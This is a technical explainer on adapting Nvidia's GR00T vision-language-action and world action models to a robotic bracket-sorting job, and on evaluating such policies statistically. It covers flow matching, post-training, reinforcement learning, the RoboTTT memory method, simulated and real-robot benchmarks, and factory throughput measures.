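The Microduck costs $399 before taxes and shipping, which Pollen calls an introductory price. That includes a game controller, but the wheels for skating come in a $39 accessory pack. A laboratory could buy 238 Microducks for the lowest listed price of one H2 Plus humanoid.

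At the launch in August, Delangue told Fried that the best-selling robots had sold around 20,000 units and that 50,000 Microducks "would be a great success", worth about $20 million. His figure for the best-selling robots must exclude robot vacuum cleaners, which sell in the millions. Pollen's previous small robot, Reachy Mini, is a fairer comparison, with more than 10,000 delivered to customers.

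Pre-orders for the Microduck have reportedly passed 20,000. That would be twice Reachy Mini's total and worth about $8 million, but less than half of Delangue's target. Pollen's launch post and product page don't give an order count, and a single total doesn't show how many people ordered in August, how many ordered after seeing the ducks with Huang in October, or how many robots are in use. Agile Robots plans to build at most 2,000 humanoids next year, so the duck could easily become the more common robot for learning this kind of work, at a tiny fraction of the revenue.

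Pollen Robotics aims to make its first deliveries before Christmas 2026 in North America, Europe and the United Kingdom, according to its launch post. The product page it put up in August was firmer, stating "Ships before Christmas 2026" without distinguishing the first orders from later ones. As of early December, there is no known public report that deliveries have begun. Someone who orders now cannot count on having a duck by Christmas, but the training code already works without one.

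## Adapting the GR00T model to a task

The Microduck's walking policy starts untrained and turns 61 numbers into 14 motor commands. A policy for the bracket job also needs camera images and a written instruction as inputs, which takes a much larger network and far more training. Nvidia has already done most of that training for GR00T, so the laboratory only has to adapt the model to its own robot, brackets and tray.

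### From images and words to a movement

Nvidia released the first model in the series, GR00T N1, in March 2025, and versions up to GR00T 1.7 keep its basic design. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes it as a vision-language-action model, which means a network that takes images and text as input and produces robot movements. For the bracket job, one prediction would go like this:

1. A vision-language model, pretrained on data from the internet, processes the camera image and the instruction "put the bracket in the tray". It represents the image as 64 lists of numbers and combines them with the words.
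2. A small encoder converts the robot's joint positions into a similar list. Each type of robot has its own encoder, so robots with different numbers of joints can share the rest of the network.
3. An action network receives all of this, along with random numbers in place of the next 16 actions. In four rounds, it turns the random numbers into usable actions.
4. A decoder for that type of robot converts the result into joint commands. The robot carries them out, and the process starts again with a new image.

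For one arm and hand with 29 joints, as in the simulation example, 16 actions come to 464 numbers. The network predicts them together, so the robot is less likely to start towards the left side of a bracket and then switch to the right.

### How the noise becomes an action

The method for the third step is flow matching. During training, a program takes a sequence of actions A from a demonstration and random noise ε of the same size, then mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

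A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network V receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, which is A − ε. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = E[ ‖V_θ(φ, A^τ, q) − (A − ε)‖² ]

where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, φ for the output of the vision-language model and q for the encoded joint positions. E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ, and ‖…‖² adds up the squared errors. *GR00T N1* prints the target with the opposite sign, but that would move the actions further from the demonstration under the paper's own update rule. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, a later Nvidia paper, give the version used here.

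To choose a movement, the robot's software starts from pure noise and repeats the following update K times, with K = 4 in GR00T N1:

A^(τ + 1/K) = A^τ + V_θ(φ, A^τ, q)/K

A simple case shows why it takes several rounds. Suppose half of the demonstrations reach around the left side of a bracket, written −1, and half around the right side, written +1. A network trained to give a single answer with the smallest squared error would output the average, 0, and drive the fingers straight into the metal. If flow matching starts from a noise value of 0.80, a perfectly trained network would produce these four rounds:

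| τ | Value before | Predicted direction | Value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 1.53 | 1.00 |

Pure noise contains no information about the side, so the first prediction points towards the average, 0. The update covers only a quarter of that distance, so the value stays positive. As the noise shrinks, a positive value becomes much more likely to belong to a right-hand demonstration, and the last two rounds move it to exactly +1. A starting value of −0.80 would end on the left side instead. With only one round, both starting values would end at 0.

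### From GR00T N1 to 1.7

Most of the changes up to GR00T 1.7 were to training and scale. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* describes training for 250,000 steps on about 1,000 data-centre processors, with an additional objective, FLARE, that teaches the network to predict features of a future image. GR00T 1.5 followed written instructions better than its predecessor on two simulated benchmarks. GR00T 1.6 has about three billion weights, compared with 2.2 billion in GR00T N1, and GR00T 1.7 added the large collection of human video.

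GR00T 1.7 still has a vision-language model and a flow-matching action network. It still bases each movement only on the current moment, with no record of what the robot did ten seconds earlier.

### What a world action model adds

GR00T 2 has a different design. A single network removes noise from future camera images and future actions together, so it predicts how the bin will look as well as how the hand should move. This makes it a world action model. If o is the current observation, l the instruction, A the actions and F the future images, a vision-language-action model learns the probability p(A | o, l), while a world action model learns

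p(F, A | o, l) = p(F | o, l) × p(A | F, o, l)

The right-hand side shows why video might help. The first factor describes how the scene will change as someone does the task, and any video of a person sorting brackets contains examples. The second factor describes which commands produce a given change. Learning it requires recordings from a robot, but they can come from other tasks, because closing a gripper looks much the same whether it holds a bracket or a cup. GR00T 2 doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but the formula shows how video without motor commands can still improve its actions.

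Predicting images also trains the network to account for the consequences of actions. If pulling one bracket drags its neighbour along, training corrects a prediction in which the neighbour stays still. A model that predicts only actions doesn't get this correction.

The direct evidence for this advantage is weaker than Nvidia suggests. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* compares two policies trained with the same recipe, data and computing power. One started from a basic version of the Cosmos 3 world model and succeeded in 28.1% of attempts on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark. The other started from a version further trained on many kinds of action data and reached 36.8%. The difference Nvidia describes is in the starting weights, so the comparison mainly supports pretraining on action data, although Nvidia attributes the gain to the architecture. To isolate the effect of predicting video, researchers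 would need to train the same network with and without that part of the loss.

World action models also have drawbacks. They are larger because they contain a whole video generator. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* warns that training on ordinary video can leave a model with a poor sense of depth, so the robot may reach too far or stop short even when the predicted images look correct. An error of one centimetre is enough to make a robot miss a bracket in a bin.

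GR00T 2 was not available to download when Nvidia presented it on 9 November. On 18 November, *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that the weights would follow in December and that Nvidia had not yet stated their licence. Nvidia's 1 December announcement included GR00T 2, but it is unclear whether the weights are out. A laboratory that wants to start now should plan around GR00T 1.7, and the data it records should remain useful if it changes models later.

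### Post-training with demonstrations

NVIDIA divides the work into preparing and checking the data, then training, running and evaluating the model. For the bracket job, the laboratory would do the following.

An operator records demonstrations by teleoperating the robot, and each recording needs a written instruction. The recordings should start with the brackets in many different positions and include any skill the robot will need later, such as using its left hand.

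The recordings have to be converted to GR00T's version of LeRobot, Hugging Face's format for robot recordings. This format stores images as video files and joint positions and commands as tables. A configuration file describes the layout, such as which columns belong to the wrist and which to the thumb. Nvidia's validation script checks the format, but someone should also replay a few recordings, because a correctly formatted file can still have the two wrist cameras swapped.

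For GR00T N1, Nvidia kept the language part of the model fixed and trained the rest. A laboratory can save memory by also leaving the vision part fixed. The researchers could then process up to 200 examples at a time on one A6000, a workstation graphics card, compared with 16 when they trained the vision part too. Leaving the vision part fixed is a sensible first choice for steel brackets under ordinary light. If the hand repeatedly reaches beside the bracket even though the cameras are calibrated, the vision part may be worth training as well.

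*PointWAM* (2026), a study of a rival model, gives training settings for GR00T 1.6 based on the official recipe. Each update uses 256 examples, and training takes 30,000 updates for a task with one arm or 60,000 for a task with two. The laboratory's 100 demonstrations of 15 seconds each, recorded 20 times a second, contain 30,000 examples, so 30,000 updates would go through each example about 256 times. This is enough for the network to memorise the recordings, so the laboratory should save several versions during training and compare them.

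A useful first check is to compare the model's predicted actions with those in a few demonstrations left out of training, which can reveal a reversed joint before the robot moves. But a low average error doesn't guarantee a good grip, because an error of two millimetres hardly affects the average and can still make the robot drop the bracket. The laboratory therefore has to run the policy on the robot too, slowly at first, and record how each failure happened.

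NVIDIA supplies tools for most of these stages: Isaac Teleop for recording, the GR00T scripts for training, Isaac Lab-Arena for testing in simulation and Isaac ROS for running the policy on the robot.

### What Nvidia reports

The figures below all come from Nvidia's own experiments on physical robots. 虎嗅网's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives most of the figures for GR00T 2.

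| Model | Robot | Tasks | Training for the task | Success | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T N1 | Fourier GR-1 humanoid | 13 tabletop tasks | 15 minutes to 3 hours of demonstrations each | 76.8% | 46.4%, Diffusion Policy |
| GR00T N1 | Fourier GR-1 humanoid | The same 13 tasks | A tenth of those demonstrations | 42.6% | 10.2%, Diffusion Policy |
| GR00T 2 | Not named | 50 tasks new to the robot | None | 40% | Not given |
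| GR00T 2 | Not named | The same 50 tasks | 1 demonstration each | 71% | Not given |
| GR00T 2 | Not named | The same 50 tasks | 5 demonstrations each | 95% | Not given |
| GR00T 2 | Not named | Lining a funnel with filter paper and wetting it | Demonstrations by people only | 65% | Not given |
| GR00T 2 | YAM arm | Assembling a toy truck | Demonstrations with a hand-held gripper only | 60% | Not given |
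| GR00T 2 with a planning model | Not named | Assembling three kinds of toy in a row | Not given | 97–98% | 71–84%, without the planning model |

Diffusion Policy is an older method that learns each task from scratch, also by removing noise. Its comparison with GR00T N1 suggests that pretraining helps most when demonstrations are scarce. With a tenth of the demonstrations, GR00T N1 did almost as well as Diffusion Policy did with all of them. Three of the tasks resemble the bracket job, including packing machine parts into a bin. On those three, GR00T N1 scored 31% to Diffusion Policy's 6.7% with a tenth of the demonstrations, and 70% to 61% with all of them. The scores include some partial credit, so the robot completed fewer tasks than they suggest.

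GR00T 2's average success rate of 40% without demonstrations gives a better idea of its reliability than the 40 of 50 tasks it completed at least once. If it never completed the other ten tasks, it averaged 50% on those 40.

The result with five demonstrations is more useful in practice. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot data per task, and a light form of post-training took about half an hour on one RTX 5090, the graphics card used in the Microduck run. This saves little for a laboratory that will sort the same bracket for a year, because recording 100 demonstrations takes only an afternoon, but it would matter much more to a workshop that gets a new part every morning. However, an average of 95% could mean that 45 tasks always work and five fail half the time, and 虎嗅网 doesn't break the results down by difficulty.

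A bigger weakness is the lack of results for GR00T 1.7 on the same 50 tasks. Without them, readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the new model and how much from the choice of tasks. When NVIDIA previewed the new model in March, it claimed the model would succeed at new tasks in new surroundings "more than twice as often" as leading vision-language-action models, but it didn't name those models or the tasks.

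Nvidia tested the effect of the training data with a better comparison. GR00T 2 learned from about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a controlled experiment, adding more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. This result supports the smaller *EgoScale* study, though both come from Nvidia.

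The funnel and toy-truck experiments tested whether a robot can use a method Nvidia calls X-Adapt to learn a task it has never performed under teleoperation. The robot still needs general recordings of its own movements, consistent with the formula for world action models, but people can demonstrate the new task with their hands or a hand-held gripper. The laboratory could demonstrate the task for a new bracket at any bench while the robot continues with the old one. Because the success rates were 60% to 65%, the laboratory would probably still want to add a few teleoperated demonstrations.

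The planning model in the last row is a general reasoning model that checks progress and responds when something goes wrong. If a part falls, it can use another tool to fix the problem before GR00T 2 continues. Adding the planning model reduced failures from 16 to 29 per 100 attempts to two or three. Many of the earlier failures must have been recoverable, since GR00T 2 still produced the movements.

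General models have also started to control robots directly, which raises the question of whether robotics needs specialised models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, beating most specialised robot models. In an Nvidia study from October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of RoboLab tasks with the help of agent software. But Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per action, longer than an operator needs for a whole bracket. For now, it makes more sense to have a general model plan the task and a faster model control the fingers.

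### When practice beats more demonstrations

The first DGX Station workflow uses reinforcement learning to improve GR00T 1.7. The launch reports don't describe the robot, reward or results. The workflow may well use Isaac Lab 3.0's library for this kind of post-training.

A typical run starts with a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. The policy makes thousands of attempts in simulation with different brackets and starting positions, and the reward can be as simple as 1 for a bracket in the tray and 0 for anything else. Because of its post-training, the policy succeeds often enough to learn from this reward, which an untrained policy would almost never receive.

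Flow matching creates a difficulty here. PPO compares how probable an action was before and after an update, but the action network produces only the action and not its probability. Developers can get around this by adding a little randomness to each round:

A^(τ + 1/K) = A^τ + V_θ(φ, A^τ, q)/K + σz

Here z is fresh random noise and σ sets its size. The normal distribution now gives each round a probability, and multiplying the four gives the probability of the whole sequence. PPO can then raise the probability of sequences that led to a good grip.

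The model also needs much more computing than a small policy. If the bracket job again takes 100 million steps and each prediction covers 16 of them, the model has to make 6.25 million predictions. GR00T N1 took 64 milliseconds per prediction on a data-centre card, so they would take 4.6 days in total. Processing many copies at once shortens this, but the simulator must also generate the camera images.

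Whether it is worth the effort depends on how the policy fails. If the policy succeeds in 2% of attempts, a batch of 1,000 contains about 20 successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000, most batches contain none, and a few extra demonstrations would help far more. Demonstrations also work better when the policy fails with a new bracket or an unfamiliar part of the bin, because an operator can show the robot what to do in minutes.

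Practice in simulation becomes more valuable once the remaining failures are rare. If a bracket slips in one demonstration out of 20, collecting 100 examples of recovery would take 2,000 demonstrations, or more than eight hours of continuous recording at 15 seconds each. A simulator can start every attempt with a slipping bracket. Reinforcement learning can also produce a policy that works faster than the operator, whereas imitation tends to copy the operator's pace. But the simulated slip has to resemble a real one, which may be hard to achieve with oily brackets that hook into one another. For those, the laboratory may do better to have a person take over whenever the robot makes a mistake and record the correction.

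No one has published success rates for GR00T 1.7 before and after the Berlin workflow. A laboratory that tries the workflow should keep the demonstration-trained policy and run it and the new policy on the same set of brackets.

### Lost skills and ignored instructions

Post-training can remove abilities as well as add them. In one GR00T N1 experiment, Nvidia's researchers placed an apple to the left of the robot's hands and asked the robot to put it in a basket. Before post-training, the robot picked up the apple with its left hand, passed it to the right and put it in the basket, though with jerky movements. After post-training on demonstrations that used only the right hand, the robot failed at the task.

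The same could easily happen with brackets. A laboratory can reduce the risk by mixing in demonstrations of older skills, training fewer parts of the network, or keeping a separate copy of the model for each job. It should still test the robot on a few old tasks after each round of post-training, since the score on the new task doesn't measure the loss of older skills.

A policy can also learn to ignore its instruction. If all 100 demonstrations show brackets going into a tray, the network can predict the right movement from the image alone, so training does not push it to use the instruction. The robot may put a bracket in the tray even when someone asks for a bolt. To check for this, the laboratory can place a bracket and a bolt side by side and alternate between the two requests without changing the scene. A policy that ignores the instruction will choose correctly only about half the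 time. The best remedy is to record demonstrations of different instructions in the same scene.

### Long tasks and RoboTTT

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a job has ten stages and the robot completes each one 90% of the time, it finishes the whole job in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of attempts. An error in one stage can also affect the next. If a part sits slightly crooked after the second stage, the robot can begin the third in a position that no demonstration covered, and its next movement is likely to be worse.

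GR00T 1.7 has no memory, which makes this harder. If the robot has to put two brackets into each opaque box, it can't tell from the outside whether a box already contains one. Jiang and colleagues found that policies without memory skipped stages or made the wrong movement when two stages looked alike. Adding an earlier image helped with one assembly task but reduced the score on another from 57% to 39.5%.

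Their RoboTTT model, which Nvidia presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, adds a small network to each layer of GR00T 1.7's action network. Ordinary weights stay fixed once training ends, but these small networks continue to change while the robot works. At each moment, the model computes two summaries of the current situation, k(t) and m(t), and adjusts the small network f so that it can produce one from the other:

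w(t) = w(t−1) − η∇‖f(k(t)) − m(t)‖²

Here w is the small network's weights and η is the size of the adjustment. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it makes the error smaller. After thousands of these adjustments, the weights contain a compressed record of the task so far. The record takes up a fixed amount of memory, so choosing an action doesn't take longer as the job goes on. In training, RoboTTT used histories of up to 8,000 moments, or four to five minutes.

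The researchers tested it on three assembly tasks using a pair of YAM arms and trained GR00T 1.7 on the same task data. The last two columns show the number of complete successes.

| Task | Average length | Robot data | GR00T 1.7 | RoboTTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy car | 2 minutes | 8 hours | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Electronic circuit | 1 minute | 6 hours | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Gear Bot, with ten stages | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

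Counting partial credit, RoboTTT averaged 79% task completion and GR00T 1.7 averaged 42%. Pretraining on longer histories also helped. In an earlier round of tests, average completion rose from 43.9% with histories of 1,000 moments to 71.5% with 8,000, and it was still rising at the longest setting.

Memory also made some new behaviour possible. Given a single video of a person building an unfamiliar circuit, RoboTTT built the same circuit in six of ten attempts. When someone removed a part the robot had already fitted, the robot put it back in 33 of 40 attempts, compared with 21 for GR00T 1.7. But with a simpler kind of memory, the robot did so in 31, so RoboTTT's method made little difference there.

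The most practical finding for the laboratory is that a robot's mistakes can be useful training data alongside a person's corrections. The researchers recorded 100 attempts at the toy car in which a person took over after the robot made mistakes. Training only on the corrections, which is the usual practice, improved scores by an average of 9%. RoboTTT improved by 36% when it also received the mistakes as part of its history, while still learning to copy only the corrections. Training GR00T 1.7 to copy the mistakes as well brought no benefit. A team that records corrections should therefore keep the failed movements and label them clearly, even if its current model can't use them.

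RoboTTT still failed eight of its ten attempts at the five-minute assembly and more than half of its attempts at the toy car. Jiang and colleagues suggest combining it with reinforcement learning, so that the policy can also practise correcting mistakes that memory alone doesn't fix.

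## Testing whether a trained robot works

Suppose the laboratory now has two bracket policies, one trained only on demonstrations and the other also trained in simulation. In a quick trial, the first puts 16 of 20 brackets in the tray and the second puts in 18. The simulation training may have helped, but the difference could also come from luck, an easier heap of brackets or a generous scorer.

### Designing a fair test

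The team should write down what counts as success before the first trial. For instance, the bracket must be in the tray within 30 seconds, no other bracket may fall out of the bin, and nobody may touch the robot. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) shows why these details matter. In one simulated trial, the robot put an orange in a bin by mistake, then completed the task and still counted as successful.

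Partial credit also needs careful interpretation, because a robot can earn it without finishing a task. RoboLab is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules. On its complex tasks, π0.5, a pretrained robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence, earned 44% of the available credit but finished only 13.5% of its attempts.

The objects should also start in the same positions for both policies. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lays a transparent picture of the planned layout over the live camera image, and a person moves the objects until the two match. This would be slow with a heap of brackets. The laboratory could instead tip out a new heap for each trial and choose at random which policy goes next, so that neither consistently gets easier heaps. Mixing the trials this way also exposes both policies to fading daylight.

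Some trials should use brackets, bins and rooms that were absent from training. RoboDojo has a simulated test of this kind, which changes the objects, lighting and background and adds up to 25 distracting items. GR00T 1.7's score fell from 3.97 points out of 100 to 0.35, and the model that scored highest in the unchanged scenes fell from 21.98 to 1.57. On two simple RoboLab tasks, π0.5 succeeded in at least 90% of attempts under altered lighting, but in only 60% when its wrist camera had moved. A laboratory with a humanoid should therefore check the position of its wrist cameras before each session.

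The test also needs a baseline. For loose brackets, the obvious choice is a conventional program that finds the top bracket with a camera and plans a grasp. *RoboGate*, a developer's forum post, reports that four learned models, including GR00T 1.6, failed every scenario in a simulated test, while a scripted controller solved them all. According to the post, the models' training didn't match the test scenes, so the result is weak evidence about the models, but it shows how easily a team could overlook a simpler solution. A person teleoperating the same robot is also a useful baseline. If the operator also drops one bracket in ten, the problem may be the hand.

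The scorer shouldn't know which policy is running, because they may favour one when the result is unclear, such as when a bracket lands on the tray's edge. A colleague can label the policies "A" and "B" and reveal which is which after scoring. In RoboDojo's tests on real robots, three people score each recording independently without knowing the policy. Chen and colleagues also run submitted models on hidden layouts, in case a developer has tuned a model to the published ones.

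Finally, the team should record how each failure happened and every time a person stepped in. Two policies might both score 90%, but missing a bracket wastes a few seconds, while jamming the robot's fingers against the bin can stop work for an hour. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports both overall results and an analysis of failures for a robot that puts a bag of accessories into the space left in a package.

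### How many trials are enough?

Eighteen successes in 20 trials is 90%, but a policy with a true success rate of 75% would sometimes do as well. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For success rates, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many laboratories ran such tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

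| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many trials. Yang and colleagues ran ten trials of each RoboLab task, so they warn that a score for a single task is only a rough indication. They recommend at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about one task or about differences of less than ten percentage points.

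Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because both results are uncertain. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and the other 90%, and each gets 20 trials, there is a 25% chance that the worse one ties or wins. The approximate number of trials needed for each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 80% and 90%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 trials each. At a minute per trial, including the reset, the team can run all 400 in just under seven hours. Telling 90% from 95% would take more than 400 trials each.

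Many published comparisons fall short of this. For example, RoboTTT built the toy car in 9 of 20 attempts and GR00T 1.7 in 3 of 20, but two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time.

A team should also decide the number of trials in advance. If it checks the score after every trial and stops as soon as its new policy is ahead, it will often conclude that the policy is better when it isn't.

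### Ten steps at 95%

In the earlier example of a ten-step job, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% lets the robot finish about 60% of its attempts instead of 35%, if the steps fail independently. To finish 95% of its attempts, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. The robot will finish more than 60% of its attempts if most failures have one cause, such as a loose camera, and so cluster in a few bad attempts. It will finish fewer if one error leads to the next. The team should therefore test the whole job as well as the steps.

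Retries help a lot. If the robot notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job 97.5%. But the robot can't reach a bracket that has fallen on the floor, so the team should count how many failures it can recover from.

### Isaac Lab-Arena and the simulated benchmarks

Developers can run hundreds of trials in simulation without resetting the objects by hand. Nvidia's open-source framework for this, Isaac Lab-Arena, is built on Isaac Lab, and Nvidia permits its commercial use. A developer chooses a robot, objects and a task, connects a policy such as GR00T, and runs many copies of the scene in parallel. The framework then reports how well the policy performed.

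In the version NVIDIA describes, the parallel copies all contain the same kind of scene with different settings, such as the position of a bracket. According to The Robot Report, the March 2026 release made it easier to build complex tasks and evaluate different tasks in parallel. Hugging Face's *Generalist Robot Policy Evaluation in Simulation with NVIDIA Isaac Lab-Arena and LeRobot* describes connecting the framework to the company's robotics library so that developers can share test scenes the way they share models.

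Isaac Lab-Arena is a tool for building tests, so its scores mean little unless the reader knows which tasks were used. A benchmark gives everyone the same tasks. In November 2026, Nvidia introduced new open benchmarks developed with partners. Docca reports that GR00T 2 ranked among the top three vision-language-action and world action models on the RoboCasa365, RoboLab, RoboDojo and MolmoSpaces benchmarks, but the post doesn't give the scores.

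RoboLab comes mainly from Nvidia's own researchers. Its 120 tasks involve picking up and placing household objects with one arm and a two-finger gripper. Some test whether the policy recognises colours, sizes and kinds of object, some whether it understands counting and positions, and some whether it can stack objects or turn them over. The policies learn only from recordings of real robots, so they can't memorise the simulator. Vague instructions cut the success rate of one policy, π0.5, from 28.0% to 15.3%.

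The scores have risen quickly. When Yang and colleagues published the benchmark in April, π0.5 led with 28.0%, and GR00T 1.6 had 7.2%. In early December, AMP1, an agent based on a language model, led Nvidia's public leaderboard with 86.0%. GR00T 2 wasn't on that list, and Nvidia had paused submissions while it revised the process. GR00T 2 would have needed about 43% to rank among the top three models of its type.

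RoboDojo is more independent of Nvidia, although it also runs on Isaac Lab. Researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking and other universities built it, and no company takes part in the official evaluation. Its 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots test generalisation, memory, precision, long jobs and unfamiliar instructions. In July, the best of 30 models succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, and GR00T 1.7 was 16th with 1.3%. Expert operators controlling the same simulated robots succeeded in 76%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 64.9% in Anthropic's own test.

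RoboDojo's July rules require developers to release a model's weights before the leaderboard lists its result as verified. GR00T 2's weights weren't public when Nvidia announced the model's ranking, so the result could not have been listed as verified under those rules.

None of these scores transfers directly to the bracket job. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RoboLab has few tasks that depend on precise force, and it doesn't test a five-fingered hand. The laboratory would learn more from building its own bin and tray in Isaac Lab-Arena and comparing successive versions of its policy there.

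### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Yang and colleagues checked RoboLab against real robots using RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and Lee set up at seven universities (*RoboArena*, 2025). The universities use the same type of robot arm but don't share a fixed list of tasks. An evaluator runs two policies on a task and compares them, and many such comparisons produce a ranking. The first round covered seven policies in more than 600 paired trials.

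RoboArena reports Elo ratings, which chess also uses. A policy rated d points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a policy with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

The four policies with both a RoboLab score and a RoboArena rating ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. Their Spearman correlation was therefore 1.00, the highest possible, because that measure compares only order. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.68. With only four policies, two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24, and unrelated scores would produce a Pearson correlation at least this far from zero about a third of the time. GR00T wasn't among the four. Nvidia claims on its leaderboard page that policies rank on RoboLab as they do in the real world, which is more than this evidence supports.

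RoboDojo allows a larger comparison because ten models have scores both in simulation and on real robots. The published averages for the two have a Spearman correlation of about 0.58 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.70. InternVLA-A1 came second on the real robots but eighth in simulation, so a shortlist of the top five models in simulation would have left it out. Chen and colleagues didn't design the simulated and real tasks to match, and scores on matched tasks might agree more closely.

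GR00T 1.6's results are another reason not to choose a model from a simulated leaderboard. Its success rate on RoboLab was about a quarter of π0.5's, but the two models performed almost equally on a real arm after both had further training for the task. NVIDIA plans for benchmark authors to publish tests on Isaac Lab-Arena that they have checked against real robots. This would help if the checks cover more than a handful of policies.

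### Outside tests of GR00T

The real-arm test was PhAIL, a benchmark Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). A single arm moves objects from one bin to another, so PhAIL is the published test closest to the bracket job. The operator doesn't know which model is running, according to the company's launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*.

Two other tests come from research papers. *VILAS* (2026) compares three models on a low-cost robot with a soft gripper. *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) examines the random noise that models like GR00T start each movement from, and proposes two changes to how they handle it.

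| Test | Date | Design | GR00T's result | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhAIL | March 2026 | Moving objects between bins, blind operator, hundreds of runs per model | GR00T 1.6 second of four, 47.7% completion | π0.5 first, 48.5% |
| *VILAS* | May 2026 | Two grasps in a row | GR00T 1.6 first of three, 58% | π0 and π0.5 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | 18 tasks on three two-armed robots, blind scoring, 180 trials per model | GR00T 1.7 sixth of ten, 1.7% | π0.5 first, 12.8% |
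| Initial-noise study | November 2026 | Ten tasks with five trials each | GR00T 1.7, 28%, or 60% with both changes | π0.5, tested with the same changes |

The difference between 47.7% and 48.5% in PhAIL is far too small to show which model is better. The difference in RoboDojo is clearer, with GR00T 1.7 succeeding in 3 of 180 trials and π0.5 in 23. Their Wilson intervals (0.6% to 4.8% and 8.7% to 18.4%) don't overlap. The human operators succeeded every time. Each model had 100 demonstrations per task, as many as the laboratory recorded for its brackets.

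The bracket policy won't necessarily fail 98% of the time. RoboDojo's tasks include plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and taking apart Lego, and most models scored zero on most of them. Stacking bowls is closer to the bracket job. In ten attempts each, GR00T 1.7 succeeded once, π0.5 six times and InternVLA-A1 seven times. A laboratory that hasn't committed to GR00T should try at least one rival model on its own brackets.

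How a team trains and runs a model also affects its results. In the initial-noise study, the two changes raised GR00T 1.7's successes from 14 to 30 out of 50, with the same demonstrations. The intervals for those success rates, 17% to 42% and 46% to 72%, don't overlap either. RoboDojo's organisers trained each model once for each type of robot, and Nvidia's engineers might have got better results with their own model.

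No one has published an independent test of the finished GR00T 2 model on a physical robot. The closest evidence is a claim from March, reported by The Robot Report, that the preview version ranked first on RoboArena. University evaluators run that benchmark, so the ranking is better evidence than a company's own test, but the preview may differ from the model Nvidia presented in November. Nvidia's November list of rankings doesn't include RoboArena.

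No one has independently tested the Agile ONE SN either, since nobody outside the two companies can buy one yet. PhAIL and RoboDojo both used arms fixed at a table. A humanoid that sways slightly as it reaches, and has to coordinate 20 joints in each hand, could do worse with the same model.

### What a factory would need to measure

Laboratories usually report the share of attempts that succeed. Factory operators also need to know how many parts the robot moves in an hour and how long it runs before it fails or someone has to help. The PhAIL benchmark measures both, as units per hour and mean time between failures or assists. Nebius, the cloud company that supports the benchmark, describes these as the numbers that matter on a shop floor.

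| | Units per hour | Completion | Time between failures or assists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person using their hands | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person teleoperating the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T 1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT, an older and simpler method | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |

If GR00T 1.6 did equally well with brackets, it would move 480 in an eight-hour shift and need help about 123 times. If each intervention took a minute, they would take about two hours in total. A person working by hand at the speed in the table could move 480 brackets in 22 minutes.

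The operator's result helps explain the gap. Even with a person in control, the robot reached only a quarter of the speed of human hands, so a policy that copied its operator perfectly would be no faster. GR00T 1.6 reached less than a fifth of the operator's speed. Better models can close the gap between GR00T and the operator, but the gap between the operator and human hands also depends on the arm, the gripper and the controls. In *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a talk about the benchmark, Positronic also reported that GR00T lost 22 percentage points when something blocked a camera, as a worker leaning over the bin might do.

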